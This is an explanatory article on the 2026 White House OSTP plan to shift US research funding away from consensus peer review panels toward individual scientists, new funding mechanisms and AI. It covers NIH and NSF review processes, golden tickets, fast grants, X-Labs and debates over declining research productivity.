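# The White House Plan to Move US Research Funding Away from Peer Review Panels and Toward Individual Scientists and AI

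## How US research funding works and what the White House published

On 21 July 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science, published *Science: A New Golden Age*, a report by its director, Michael Kratsios. A budget memo to federal agencies came with it. In them, the White House asks the agencies that fund American research to rely less on peer review, here meaning the judging of grant applications by other scientists, and to favor individual scientists over established universities. It also wants artificial intelligence at the center of research.

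The two agencies that matter most to the dispute are the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for biomedical research, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which supports university research across the sciences. Both rely on panels of outside scientists who score and discuss applications together.

### Who spends the $200 billion

Kratsios puts federal spending on research and development at roughly $200 billion a year, and official figures support this. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a statistical office inside NSF, tracks how much agencies commit each fiscal year, which runs from October through September. Its *Federal R&D Obligations Increased 4.4% in FY 2024* lists $194.2 billion for 2024 and a preliminary $194.1 billion for 2025. NCSES's *Federal budget authority for R&D and R&D plant, by budget function* gives $199.3 billion for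 2024, using a slightly different measure that counts the spending Congress authorized and includes research facilities.

About half of this is military, and most of the military half has little to do with university research. The Defense Department's $93.4 billion in 2025 included $82.1 billion for experimental development, according to NCSES's *Preliminary federal obligations for research and experimental development*. Of that $82.1 billion, $70.6 billion went to major systems, the category for weapons and other large equipment. Basic research got $3.0 billion. The table below gives figures in billions of dollars for fiscal year 2025 and draws on NCSES's *Preliminary federal obligations for research and experimental development, by agency and performer*.

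| Agency | Research and development | Share of federal total | Amount going to universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | 93.4 | 48% | 5.2 |
| Health and Human Services | 47.7 | 25% | 26.9 |
| (NIH alone) | (44.1) | (23%) | (25.7) |
| Energy | 16.0 | 8% | 1.0 |
| NASA | 10.9 | 6% | 1.8 |
| Commerce | 9.8 | 5% | 0.5 |
| NSF | 6.8 | 4% | 5.4 |
| All others | 9.3 | 5% | 1.8 |
| Total | 194.1 | | 42.7 |

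At most about $42 billion, a little over a fifth of all federal research and development money, could pass through panels at NIH and NSF. This figure excludes the $9.1 billion NIH keeps for its own laboratories and administration and the very small amount NSF keeps. It is an upper limit because it includes some $900 million for standing federally funded research centers alongside ordinary grants. Other agencies, including NASA and the Department of Energy, also send some proposals to outside reviewers, but they pay universities far less.

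NIH and NSF supply nearly three quarters of the federal research money that universities receive ($31.2 billion of $42.7 billion). A change in how review panels work would therefore affect most federal research funding at universities, even though it would leave most of the $200 billion untouched.

Companies fund about 75 percent of all American research and development, according to 2024 figures reported in *Washington Update*, the newsletter of FASEB, a federation of biological research societies. Much of the case in Kratsios's report is based on the growth of private research. But the federal government is still the largest funder of basic research, at 40.6 percent.

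### One application at NIH

An application to NIH goes first to the agency's Center for Scientific Review. A referral office there checks that it is complete, then assigns it to one of NIH's institutes and to a panel with the right expertise, which NIH calls a study section. Most members of a study section are scientists from outside the federal government. Applicants can request a particular institute and study section, and Vanderbilt School of Medicine recommends that its researchers do so.

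Members receive the applications several weeks before they meet. Reviewers give each one a preliminary score on every criterion and another for its overall impact. Under the procedure in NIH's 2017 page *First-Level Peer Review*, the group does not discuss any application that the members unanimously place in roughly the bottom half. No institute funds half of its applications, so NIH sees little point in debating the lower-ranked ones. Their applicants still get the reviewers' written critiques.

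The panel discusses the rest, and every voting member scores each one. NIH averages those scores into a final overall impact score and, where applicable, adds a percentile that ranks the application against others (Cobb, 2026, *NIH Proposes Changes to Peer Review Reporting Outcomes*). The members do not have to agree, and the "consensus" Kratsios objects to comes partly from the averaging. An application that two members admire and three distrust will tend to score worse than one that all five think is good, and so it loses out when money is short.

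A summary statement then sets out the score and the critiques. The institute's advisory council conducts the second level of review and considers whether the work fits the institute's mission, according to NIH's *The Peer Review Process*. At NIAID, the NIH institute for allergy and infectious diseases, the council must recommend an application before the institute can fund it. The institute makes the final decision, based mainly on the score.

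This process takes most of a year. On Vanderbilt's calendar for fellowship applicants, an application due on 8 April goes to a study section in June or July and a council in August or October, and the fellowship can start in September or December at the earliest. Kratsios writes that some federal grants now take nearly two years from submission to award.

OSTP cannot abolish these panels by memo, because Congress wrote the two levels of review into section 492 of the Public Health Service Act (NIH, *Peer Review Process*, archived policy page). NIH has more freedom in how it uses the scores, and it had begun to use that freedom months before Kratsios's report. Many institutes used to publish a payline, a cutoff score or percentile that largely settled which applications they would fund. NIH (2025) announced that from January 2026 its institutes would stop relying on paylines and would weigh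 the score together with the rest of the review, the agency's priorities and its budget. In guidance from August 2026, NIH (2026) still called scientific merit "the primary driver", though one official quoted there said that "we are no longer focusing on a single score". That same month, the agency asked for public comment on changing how it reports review outcomes.

A government shutdown in the autumn of 2025 showed the scale of NIH peer review. Jacobson (2026), the head of the Center for Scientific Review, reports in *Recent Developments in NIH Peer Review* that when staff returned on 13 November, after 43 days, more than 32,000 applications still awaited review in a round that should have been nearly over. NIH had by then cancelled 379 meetings involving more than 15,000 reviewers. To catch up, it had panels discuss fewer applications and shortened the summary statements, and in April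 2026 it extended both measures, FASEB reported. Applicants in 2026 were therefore less likely to get a full panel discussion than those a few years earlier, regardless of the White House plan.

NSF gives more weight to a single official. A program officer, the employee who runs a funding program, gathers reviews from outside scientists, often through a panel, and recommends which proposals to fund. A more senior official approves the choice. The panel's ratings are advisory, so the program officer can pass over a highly rated proposal to keep a balance of fields, methods or risk. Unlike NIH, NSF has no advisory council that rules on each application. Kratsios asks agencies to give program officers more discretion, which would extend NSF's current practice but be a larger change for NIH.

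### The report and its model

Kratsios wrote his report in reply to a letter of 26 March 2025, in which President Trump asked him how the United States could keep its lead in critical technologies, revive its research enterprise, and use science to better the lives of all Americans. The report is 123 pages long (Cobb, 2026, *OSTP Releases "Science: A New Golden Age"*). Kratsios argues that research spending has grown while breakthroughs have slowed, and that funding has come to depend on "a narrow set of legacy institutions". He wants agencies to try other ways of choosing research, such as quick small grants and letting a single reviewer champion a proposal. He also wants them to expand the Genesis Mission, the federal program for AI in science.

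The model is *Science: The Endless Frontier*, which the engineer Vannevar Bush delivered to the White House in July 1945. Bush had run the government's wartime research office, and President Roosevelt had asked him how to organize science in peacetime. He answered that government should pay for basic research, because private funders would neglect work in which the public had a strong interest. Universities would pursue fundamental questions and industry would turn the results into products, a sequence that later writers called the linear model. Kratsios agrees that government should fund basic research but rejects the linear model. He says discovery now moves back and forth between basic science and engineering, and much of it happens inside companies.

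Donovan (2026) points out in *OSTP Vision for Science is a 'Golden Age' for Corporations* that Bush attached his advisory committees' reports, so a reader can trace his proposals to the people who made them, and that he covered details such as patent rights and committee members' pay. Kratsios writes that he consulted widely with entrepreneurs, university researchers and venture capitalists, but he includes no such committee reports. Donovan, a former OSTP official who now works for the advocacy group Stand Up for Science, is a hostile reader and calls the recommendations vague. That is fair of some passages in the report but less so of the memo, which specifies application length ("just a few pages") and review times ("under one month") for fast grants.

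Bush's report was also only a proposal. Congress founded NSF through the National Science Foundation Act of 1950, five years after the report called for a foundation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*.

### What the documents can compel

The report has no legal force. It is advice to the president, with suggestions for agencies, universities, companies and philanthropies. Donovan's description of it as "just a policy document" is dismissive but legally accurate.

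The memo, M-26-16, carries more weight because Russell Vought, director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), signed it alongside Kratsios. OMB draws up the budget request that the president sends to Congress, so an agency that ignores its priorities risks a smaller share of that request. The memo's language is mostly mild, although the White House press release of 21 July, *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery*, says it contains "specific directives", and Pierce's summary for medical colleges, *OSTP Releases Report and Recommendations for Reshaping Scientific Enterprise*, also refers to directives. The memo lists priorities for agencies "to consider, as appropriate" in their budgets for fiscal year 2028, which begins in October 2027. On new funding methods, it uses the phrases "should consider", "are encouraged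 to" and "should study, pilot, and evaluate". Agencies must stay within their existing legal authority in anything they adopt.

In one passage, the memo orders each agency with at least $3 billion in research and development funding for fiscal year 2026 to send OSTP and OMB an action plan within 90 days, by 19 October 2026. The plan must name specific steps, timelines and responsible offices for each practice in the memo's second half, including new funding methods and research on how well those methods work. It must also cover how the agency spends its 2026 and 2027 budgets, so the White House wanted some changes well before the 2028 budget could take effect. By NCSES's count, seven departments and agencies exceeded $3 billion in 2025: Defense, Health and Human Services (the parent of NIH), Energy, NASA, Commerce, NSF and, narrowly, Agriculture.

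Congress decides how much money research gets, and it need not follow the president's proposals. The administration proposed deep research cuts for fiscal year 2026, but lawmakers largely preserved core research funding when they finished the appropriations in January 2026, according to *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*, from the mechanical engineers' society ASME. Within the sums Congress grants, and within laws such as the one on NIH review, an agency can start a fast-grant program or give a program officer more say without asking for a vote. The parts of the plan about choosing research could therefore advance even if Congress rejects every budget figure the president sends. Even so, Kratsios said at a House science committee hearing on 22 July that he hoped to work with Congress to write the recommendations into law, according to Eos,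 the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union.

### The headlines and the texts

News reports made the plan sound more like a transfer of funds. The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 21 July with *White House to Redirect Billions in Research Funds Toward AI* (Ramkumar, 2026). TechRadar followed a day later with *White House wants to shift billions of dollars of research funding* (Collins, 2026), whose headline described the money as moving from "slow consensus peer review" to individual scientists and AI. The South China Morning Post also put the amount in the billions in *Trump to steer billions from universities to AI and individual scientists* (Chow, 2026).

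The memo doesn't specify how much money agencies should move. Ramkumar is more careful in the article's opening paragraphs than the headline is, writing that the guidance will help shape a federal research budget of roughly $200 billion a year. The headline's "billions" is plausible as a forecast of what agencies might do under pressure from OMB, since five percent of NIH's research budget alone is $2.2 billion. Kratsios and Vought ask agencies to raise the share of money going to the physical sciences and engineering, to favor fellowships that researchers can carry between institutions, and to treat the Genesis Mission as a central priority. But as of 21 July, nobody had announced a decision to redirect money.

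At the hearing the next day, Kratsios told the committee that agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission. Kovac (2026) reported the pledge in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, published in Scientific American. Kratsios also testified that total federal research funding was set to fall in 2027.

The press release urges agencies to diversify funding "beyond slow consensus peer review". Kratsios similarly writes "Move beyond consensus-driven peer review" in the summary of his report. But in the memo, which agencies must respond to, he and Vought say agencies should "supplement" conventional panel review with methods better suited to high-risk research, early-career scientists and ideas that fall between disciplines. They write that panel review "excels at advancing established lines of inquiry", but that panels "tend to skew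 toward funding more incremental advances".

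## The new ways of choosing whom to fund

Kratsios frames his objection to panels as a problem of hidden information. A funder cannot directly observe how good a research idea is, and the applicant and a few specialists usually know more about it than the agency does. Peer review is one way to learn what they know. He accepts that panels can tell good science from bad but doubts they can tell the exceptional from the merely good, especially when an agency can fund only one proposal in ten. He also suspects that panels are too convenient for officials, who can attribute a dull choice to "the scientific community" if they follow a panel but may face questions from Congress if they make a bold choice that fails.

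He proposes several methods, and in their memo he and Vought push some harder than others. They say agencies should expand their use of prizes and propose more long grants in their 2028 budgets, but need only "consider" fast grants. Last, they list golden tickets, advance market commitments, regranting and quadratic funding as ideas for agencies to study and pilot with OMB and OSTP.

### Golden tickets

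A golden ticket lets one reviewer get a proposal funded, or recommended for funding, without the panel's agreement. Suppose five reviewers score two proposals out of 10. Proposal A gets a 7 from every reviewer, for an average of 7.0. Proposal B gets 10, 10, 5, 4 and 4, for an average of 6.6. If there is money for only one, A would normally get it because its average is higher. But either of the two reviewers who gave B a 10 could use a golden ticket to pick B instead.

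The ticket in effect replaces the average score with the highest one. This allows B to be funded despite its three doubters, but it would also allow funding for a proposal with scores of 10, 2, 2, 2 and 2, even if all four low scorers had noticed the same fatal error. A funder therefore has to limit the number of tickets, and probably has to set a minimum standard for proposals that win one. Kratsios and Vought don't suggest how many tickets to issue in the memo, but they insist that anything funded this way be rigorous enough for "Gold Standard Science", the administration's name for its research-quality rules.

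Kratsios takes the idea from a private foundation in Denmark, which combines golden tickets with blind review, in which reviewers do not see an applicant's career history. He expects the combination to help younger and less prominent researchers. He also thinks it attracts better reviewers, since people with strong judgment may prefer a job that lets them act on it.

The memo is more cautious, because ticket holders would only "recommend" a proposal and someone else would still make the award. The holders would be "individual agency technical reviewers", which could mean agency staff, outside scientists or both. The change would be modest at NSF, where a program officer can already pass over the panel's favorites and would mainly learn from a ticket that one reviewer felt strongly. It could matter more at NIH, where the panel's score has traditionally counted for more, but an advisory council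 would still have to review the application.

NSF has gone furthest. By July its Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships (TIP), which supports work on turning research into usable technology, had begun a pilot. On 10 September Brian Stone, who is performing the duties of NSF director, announced wider experiments. *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (Stone, 2026) lists golden tickets, new ways of measuring a proposal's novelty, and distributed review, in which applicants typically judge one another's proposals. Stone still calls NSF's existing merit review the gold standard, so he is presenting these methods as additions to it.

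### Fast grants and long grants

A fast grant saves time mostly by leaving out the panel. The applicant writes a few pages, a program officer or a handful of reviewers read them, and the agency decides within days or weeks. NSF has offered two such grants for years, EAGER for risky exploratory work and RAPID for urgent research. Kratsios complains that NSF underuses its fast grants and is often late with them. He would like agencies to learn from a privately funded American program in which applications took 30 minutes to write and decisions took 48 hours, instead of the usual six to nine months.

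The memo's one-month limit is much looser than that, and agencies only have to consider such grants where they have the authority and the money. Stone says NSF is expanding short grants with applications of a few pages and "rapid funding decisions", but he doesn't specify how many days those decisions will take.

Fast grants are small so that a hurried mistake wastes little money. When an award pays only for a first test of an idea, a good result still gives the researcher evidence for a full application later.

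Long grants are meant to encourage riskier research. NIH's standard project grant, the R01, typically pays about $250,000 a year for work the applicant has specified in advance. Kratsios argues that relying too much on such grants pushes researchers toward safe projects. He points to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder that gives its chosen scientists roughly $10 million over seven years, asks for little reporting and tolerates early failure. The federal government already runs two similar programs on a smaller scale, the NIH Director's Pioneer Award and the Defense Department's Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship.

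In the memo, Kratsios and Vought ask for more awards that run, ideally, for five years or longer. The agency would set aside all the money in the first year, leaving less for other awards that year. It would review progress periodically and could take the money back to spend elsewhere. A scientist with one of these grants would not have to worry about renewal every year, but the grant's security would depend on performance measures that the memo leaves to the agencies.

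On 17 August, NSF released 12 funding notices worth more than $1.5 billion for foundational research. According to Stone, applicants can request awards of five years or longer. Because these long awards are optional, the amount that will go to them will not be known until applicants have made their requests and program officers have decided. NIH (2026) announced in October that it plans to make wider use of the R35, an award that supports an investigator's whole line of research instead of one project.

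### Fellowships that move with the researcher

Under an ordinary grant, the agency pays the university, and a student or junior scientist works on whatever the lead researcher has promised to do. A portable fellowship funds an individual, who can use it at any qualifying institution and keep it after moving to another.

The model is NSF's Graduate Research Fellowship Program, which dates from 1952 and gives doctoral students three years of support. Kratsios and Vought want agencies to favor programs like it so that universities have to compete for young researchers, and they want recipients to choose their own supervisors and topics. They also ask agencies to track funded researchers over many years, partly so that scientists do not have to reapply at each new career stage.

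The memo would also change how agencies pick recipients. Kratsios and Vought prefer reasoning tests, subject competitions, engineering portfolios and standardized scores such as the SAT to essays, referrals from institutions and polished credentials. They suggest that agencies consider a service requirement after the fellowship. This could limit the freedom that portability should bring, but they define service so broadly (academic research, a startup, defense work, government or the military) that most people who stayed in science would meet the requirement anyway.

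At the White House science summit on 8 October, the Department of Energy announced a $100 million fellowship for four-year PhDs that combine AI with science or engineering. NSF has also started a pilot, Accelerated Bachelor's to PhD, to shorten the route from a first degree to a doctorate. Both would speed up training, which is a separate aim from letting students take their funding with them when they leave.

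### Prizes and promises to buy

A prize pays only for a result, while a grant pays for effort whether or not the project works. Kratsios cites the Grand Challenge run by the defense research agency DARPA, which helped start the self-driving vehicle industry, and a private $10 million prize for suborbital spaceflight that led competing teams to spend hundreds of millions of dollars. In another contest, three students of computer science and robotics read ancient scrolls from Herculaneum that nobody could unroll. He concedes that prizes are a poor fit for open-ended research, because the funder has to know what it wants.

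The memo sets a target for prizes of at least three private dollars for each federal one, so a $10 million federal prize should bring in at least $30 million of private investment. If agencies count as Kratsios does in the spaceflight example, the $30 million includes what losing teams spend. This saves the government money but is risky for entrants, who must find the money before they know whether they will win. Companies can do that more easily than a new professor can. The target will probably also steer agencies toward problems with a commercial payoff, since investors have little reason to fund others.

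Stone says NSF will announce a series of Grand Research Challenges and use milestone-based payments more often. NSF would set the objective and leave the method to the scientists. NIH says only that it will continue to use prizes.

In an advance market commitment, a buyer promises to buy something that does not yet exist, provided it meets a specification. If an agency promised to buy 100 microscopes at $1 million each once someone could build them to a stated precision, a manufacturer could show investors a likely $100 million in sales before starting work.

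Such a promise works only to the extent that developers trust it, and the memo's version is much weaker than the report's. In the report, Kratsios describes a commitment that "guarantees a market", while in the memo he and Vought describe one that would "signal demand", subject to available appropriations. An agency that does not yet have the money from Congress cannot guarantee a market, so a careful investor would discount its promise.

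### Letting more people decide

Regranting gives money to scientists or intermediaries who then choose the final recipients. Kratsios reasons that the people best placed to notice a promising idea early often have no power to fund it, while funders do not hear about it in time. He suggests that an agency could either fund an outside organization that builds its own portfolio of projects or give many scientists a small sum each to pass on to somebody else. He also mentions paying scouts to find promising people and projects for grantmakers.

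In the second version, scientists could not give the money to anyone at their own institution. That rule deals with the most obvious conflict of interest, but it would not stop a scientist from funding a former student, or two friends at different universities from funding each other. The memo tells agencies that any new mechanism must strictly follow their conflict-of-interest policies. Those policies would need the most work for regranting, because hundreds of part-time grantmakers are harder to supervise than one program officer.

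Quadratic funding spreads the decision more widely still. Many people give small amounts to the projects they like, and a central fund tops up each project according to a formula. The total a project receives is the square of the summed square roots of the contributions:

total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

If 100 people give $1 each, the square root of each gift is 1, the roots add up to 100, and the total is 100², or $10,000. The donors supply $100 of this and the central fund supplies $9,900. If 25 people give $4 each, the total is (25 × 2)², or $2,500. If one person gives $100, the total is 10², or $100, so the central fund adds nothing. Donors give $100 in all three cases, and the totals differ only because the number of donors differs.

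Kratsios says the method has shown promise for open-source software, but there is no evidence yet from science. Two difficulties already seem likely from the arithmetic. A donor could turn $100 into $10,000 by splitting it among 100 false identities, so the scheme needs reliable checks on who is giving. Large fields also have more potential donors than small ones, so a problem that only forty people in the world understand would receive little money.

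Quadratic funding favors proposals that many people like a little, whereas a golden ticket rescues a proposal that one reviewer loves and others dislike. An agency might sensibly use tickets for odd ideas and quadratic funding for shared tools, such as software or databases, where the number of people who want something is a fair guide to its value. In their memo, Kratsios and Vought list quadratic funding under "more speculative approaches", next to "eigenfunding", which they do not define.

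### The ARPA model

At DARPA, a single program manager picks a technical problem, selects the researchers and assembles them into teams, without needing a panel's consent. Managers justify a program by answering a standard set of questions, the Heilmeier Catechism, about what gap it fills and why filling it matters. Congress has since created similar agencies for energy (ARPA-E) and health (ARPA-H).

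An NSF program officer mostly chooses among the proposals that scientists send in, while an ARPA program manager first decides what the proposals should be about. In the memo, Kratsios and Vought ask agencies to move their program officers closer to the ARPA role by giving them "genuine discretion" to define problems and build a portfolio. They want to recruit scientists, engineers, entrepreneurs and philanthropists for limited terms, with competitive pay and more prestige. Kratsios attributes DARPA's success to hiring the right managers and then trusting them, which makes recruitment the hard part. If an agency gave that discretion to the wrong people, each one's mistakes would affect a whole portfolio.

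Short terms can also create conflicts of interest. Somebody who comes from industry for a few years and plans to go back will know many of the applicants and may later work for one of them. Along with the added discretion, the memo therefore asks for strict enforcement of conflict-of-interest rules for everyone involved in funding decisions.

### X-Labs and focused research organizations

Golden tickets and fast grants change how an agency chooses whom to fund. X-Labs, a program that NSF launched in May 2026, changes who can receive the money by funding independent research teams outside universities for a limited time.

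Kratsios argues that American science neglects mid-sized projects, which need tens of millions of dollars, ten to a hundred people and about five years. One of his examples is mapping the wiring of a mammal's brain. University labs rely on students and postdocs who leave after a few years, and companies have little reason to pay for data that their competitors could also use. National laboratories have permanent staff but are slow to hire and change direction.

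Private donors have been funding one alternative, the focused research organization (FRO), a nonprofit that hires professional scientists and engineers to remove a single obstacle, publishes its data and tools, and then closes. Correa (2026), in *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need*, recounts that Adam Marblestone and Sam Rodriques proposed the idea to federal agencies in 2020, found they weren't ready, and turned to philanthropy. The nonprofit Convergent Research has since launched ten FROs with hundreds of millions of dollars in donations. Correa credits the model with the largest map yet of which drugs bind to which targets in the body, and with a 27-fold cut in the cost of proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins. He writes for the Federation of American Scientists and helped promote the original proposal, so he has reason to favor the model, and ten young organizations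 are a small sample.

*Launching X-Labs for Transformative Science Funding*, an earlier policy paper from rebuilding.tech, called for 20 X-Labs with $10 million to $50 million a year each, or $200 million to $1 billion a year in total. NSF has announced up to $1.5 billion over ten years for its program, an average of at most $150 million a year, which is less than the proposal's minimum.

Each chosen team first gets up to $1.5 million for a "phase zero" of about nine months. Physics World's *National Science Foundation's X-Labs initiative draws fire as 'terrible idea'* reports that teams which continue will receive $10 million to $50 million a year for two to three years. If each lab received the top rate for three years, the entire $1.5 billion would pay for ten labs. Phase zero is due to start in December 2026, according to R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility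 but leaves key questions unanswered*. The large awards should therefore begin in autumn 2027, and the first labs would finish in late 2029 or 2030.

Adam Russell, who runs the program and previously worked at DARPA and ARPA-H, told Ruiz (2026), in *A New Model for Science Funding*, that NSF wants to bet on teams instead of projects, and that the first phase is meant to give it some evidence before it commits large sums. In those nine months, teams must make enough technical progress to take NSF "from disbelief to doubt", a phrase Russell brought from DARPA. They also use the time to work out what sort of organization they should be.

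NSF pays teams through other transaction agreements, which are contracts exempt from many of the rules for ordinary grants, and releases money when a team reaches a milestone. ExecutiveGov reports that NSF expects the teams to make decisions "in days not weeks" and to keep control of their own hiring, partnerships, intellectual property and spending. Senior staff may not be citizens of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, but citizens of those countries can fill other posts.

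A university can lead a team in phase zero if it plans to spin the lab out as an independent organization, according to *The Institute for Progress and Science*, which cites an NSF webinar for applicants. Correa sees this as an opportunity for university researchers to do large team projects with less administration.

The first two topics were scientific instruments for sensing and imaging, and components for linking quantum systems. On 16 September, NSF opened a third competition, on AI for physical systems, and named two more topics for later in 2026: "From Sequence to Function" and "Computation at the Limit of Physics". In October, NIH said it would join NSF in developing X-Labs for biomedical problems. The two agencies still have to ask researchers which problems the labs should work on.

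Critics object mostly to where the money might come from. Physics World reports that NSF could pay for X-Labs by cutting its existing directorates by as much as 30 percent, and quotes Neal Lane, a former NSF director, who called the program a "terrible idea" that would come at the expense of basic research. Correa replies that TIP is paying for X-Labs out of its own budget and that the program amounts to about two percent of NSF's budget. Two percent is about right, since $150 million is 2.2 percent of the $6.8 billion that NSF spent on research and development in 2025. X-Labs alone could not require a 30 percent cut. But TIP's budget is part of NSF's, so if Congress holds the total steady while TIP grows, the other directorates will shrink.

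Correa acknowledges that Pierre Azoulay, an MIT economist whose work on the Howard Hughes institute supports part of Kratsios's case, is skeptical that government money is the right way to expand independent labs. A donor can close a failing FRO without explaining the decision to anyone, but NSF will have to show that it can close one under political scrutiny.

### Metascience units

Metascience is the study of how science is organized and funded. A metascience unit would run experiments on funding methods inside an agency. Kratsios suggests that NIH could choose at random which study sections use golden tickets, then compare the novelty and citation counts of research funded by sections with and without them. NSF could compare the results of fast grants and standard grants, and the Defense Department could vary how much discretion its program managers have.

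He knows that program offices may not want to take part. In the report, he proposes that each unit answer directly to the head of the agency and have the authority to compel participation. He warns that without such authority, the units will become "compliance operations producing reports". He also suggests a budget from which the unit could reward program managers who join an experiment. The memo leaves out most of this, including the direct line to the agency head and the power to compel participation. It says agencies "should assess whether" to set up metascience capabilities, at a level high enough to bring about change across the agency.

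In the memo, Kratsios and Vought ask agencies to follow the later careers of applicants who narrowly missed getting a grant as well as those who got one. This could considerably improve the quality of the evidence. People just above and just below a cutoff tend to be similar, so comparing their later achievements helps show what effect the grant had.

Faherty (2026), in *New Science's Report on the NSF*, supports reform and thinks NSF favors overly conservative research, but he argues that nobody can yet judge most of the proposed remedies. Experiments are scarce. The harder problem is that scientists have no rigorous and widely accepted way to measure the quality of research. The result of a golden ticket trial could easily depend on whether it counts citations after three years or looks for breakthroughs after fifteen.

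NSF announced an Office of Metascience in September. On 8 October it described the office as a testbed for new review and funding methods, promised to share its experiments and findings, and said it would work with Britain's main public research funder, UK Research and Innovation. NSF had yet to advertise for a head of the office. The British government has had a metascience unit since 2024. In its first year, the unit reported on distributed review, awarding some grants partly by lottery, and how consistently reviewers judge.

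Some American researchers doubt that the office will be free to report what it finds. Mary Feeney, who once ran NSF's program on the science of science, said that many people at NSF probably want such an office, but that it has to be independent and trusted (Zhang 2026, *Researchers Skeptical of NSF Metascience Plan*). The office could partly address this concern by publishing a fixed plan for each experiment before the results come in.

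NIH's position is less clear. In July Kratsios wrote that NIH had "recently created" a metascience office, but in October NIH said it "plans to establish its first". The agency also describes a different job for the office, focused more on whether other scientists can reproduce published findings than on how NIH picks its grants. Such an office could be valuable but might not answer Kratsios's questions about panels.

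### The action plans

The memo's wording is mild enough that an agency may consider golden tickets and decide against them. But the largest research agencies owed the White House action plans by 19 October, which puts some pressure on them. An agency that decides against golden tickets has to tell the office that draws up its budget what it will do instead.

Agencies could comply without changing much. Kratsios and Vought group the practices under four headings: new funding mechanisms, technical talent, learning from experiments, and closer ties with the wider economy. They ask for actions on "each R&D priority practice", which could mean the four headings or the two dozen or so items beneath them. If it means the headings, an agency could cover new mechanisms with one fast-grant pilot and not try regranting. The acceptable actions include new funding competitions and internal reorganizations,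 but also "statements to the research community", which cost much less than a competition.

Agencies request new money in their separate 2028 budget submissions. An agency could therefore promise a golden-ticket pilot in its action plan, but the memo's call for more five-year grants falls mainly outside that plan because Kratsios and Vought frame it as a 2028 budget proposal.

The memo does not require agencies to publish their plans, but Stone's statement of 10 September gives outsiders a fair idea of NSF's direction. He published it more than five weeks before the deadline, explicitly tied it to the memo, and promised further announcements in the following weeks and months.

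### The October summit

The White House gathered the agencies' announcements at a summit on 8 October, also called Science: A New Golden Age, and put their total value at $6 billion. *The Week of Oct 12, 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the American Institute of Physics, reports that eleven companies pledged $2.4 billion of this, or 40 percent, in computing credits and AI tools for the Genesis Mission. Nvidia promised the most, $1 billion, while AMD offered half that amount and OpenAI a fifth of it. Agencies cannot turn these in-kind gifts into research grants. The White House also counted the Energy Department's $100 million fellowship and experiments with research funding and peer review.

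The table shows the main announcements on funding methods, how far each had progressed by the end of the summit, and the earlier NSF money behind them. NSF has used the figure of $1.5 billion for two different things, X-Labs and its core research notices.

| Announcement | Stage reached by 8 October 2026 |
|---|---|
| NSF core research notices, over $1.5 billion, with awards of five years or more on request | Notices published in August |
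| NSF X-Labs, up to $1.5 billion over ten years | Competitions under way; first small contracts due in December |
| Energy Department graduate fellowship, $100 million | Program announced |
| NIH recruitment of 100 early-career scientists to its own laboratories | Launched, to run over three years |
| NSF Office of Metascience | Being set up; no head yet |
| NSF golden tickets and distributed review | Intention to experiment more widely |
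| NSF Grand Research Challenges | Promised |
| NIH metascience office | Planned |
| NIH wider use of R35 awards | Planned |
| NIH and NSF biomedical X-Labs | Planned; topics still to be chosen |

NSF itself described "plans to launch" programs that day and referred to the August notices for the funding. NASA (2026) announced two new initiatives in science and technology.

NIH had made the most progress in actual awards. In fiscal year 2026 it gave 1,648 early-stage investigators their own R01 or an equivalent grant, the highest number on record and 25 percent above the ten-year average of 1,323. This serves one of Kratsios's main aims, supporting early-career scientists, but the grants still go through study sections, NIH's peer review panels.

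## The administration's case that American science has slowed

Kratsios wants new ways of choosing research because he believes American science has slowed, partly due to how the government funds it. He points first to changes outside the funding system, noting that companies now pay for most American research and that China has caught up with the United States in research spending. Within the system, he thinks paperwork takes up too much of researchers' time, established scientists crowd out newcomers, and agencies face no consequences for backing the wrong work. He says federal research still earns a high return, but that an "increasingly calcified system" has driven up the cost of progress.

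The claim about cost matters most because, if research were as productive as ever, the other complaints would describe a system that is annoying rather than failing.

### The rising cost of an advance

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, supply the main economic evidence. They treat growth in a technology as the product of two things:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

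The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by a scientist's wage, so it reflects spending on equipment as well as on people. If growth stays constant while that number rises, research productivity must be falling.

The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip has grown by about 35 percent a year for half a century, but the effective number of researchers behind that growth rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Research productivity therefore fell by about 7 percent a year. An essay in Asterisk magazine gives the paper's figures for farming, where crop yields grew by a steady 1.5 percent a year from 1969 to 2009 while research effort rose between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. Across the whole economy, research effort has grown 20-fold since the 1930s, and productivity growth has slowed.

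For medicine, Kratsios also cites a 2012 paper by Jack Scannell and colleagues on what drug researchers call Eroom's law (Moore's law, about computer chips, spelled backward). He says the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending has fallen about eighty-fold since 1950, halving roughly every nine years. He also points out that NIH's budget doubled between 1998 and 2003, from $13.6 billion to $27.1 billion, without a proportional rise in breakthrough treatments.

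*Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review by Clancy published by the OECD, finds considerable agreement among economists that steady percentage growth takes more and more research. They disagree about whether steady percentage growth is the right thing to expect. American corn yields, for example, rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year between 1980 and 2008, with roughly constant research effort. That was a gain of 1.5 percent at the start, when yields were near 100 bushels, but only 1 percent at the end, when they were near 150. Bloom and his coauthors would count that as falling research productivity, but it could also be counted as constant, since about the same research effort added the same amount of corn each year.

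Another objection is that progress often comes from replacing one technology with another, as cars replaced horses, so a single technology can stagnate while the economy as a whole advances. Bloom and colleagues tried to account for this by looking at broad measures such as company sales and years of life saved and, according to Clancy, found the same pattern.

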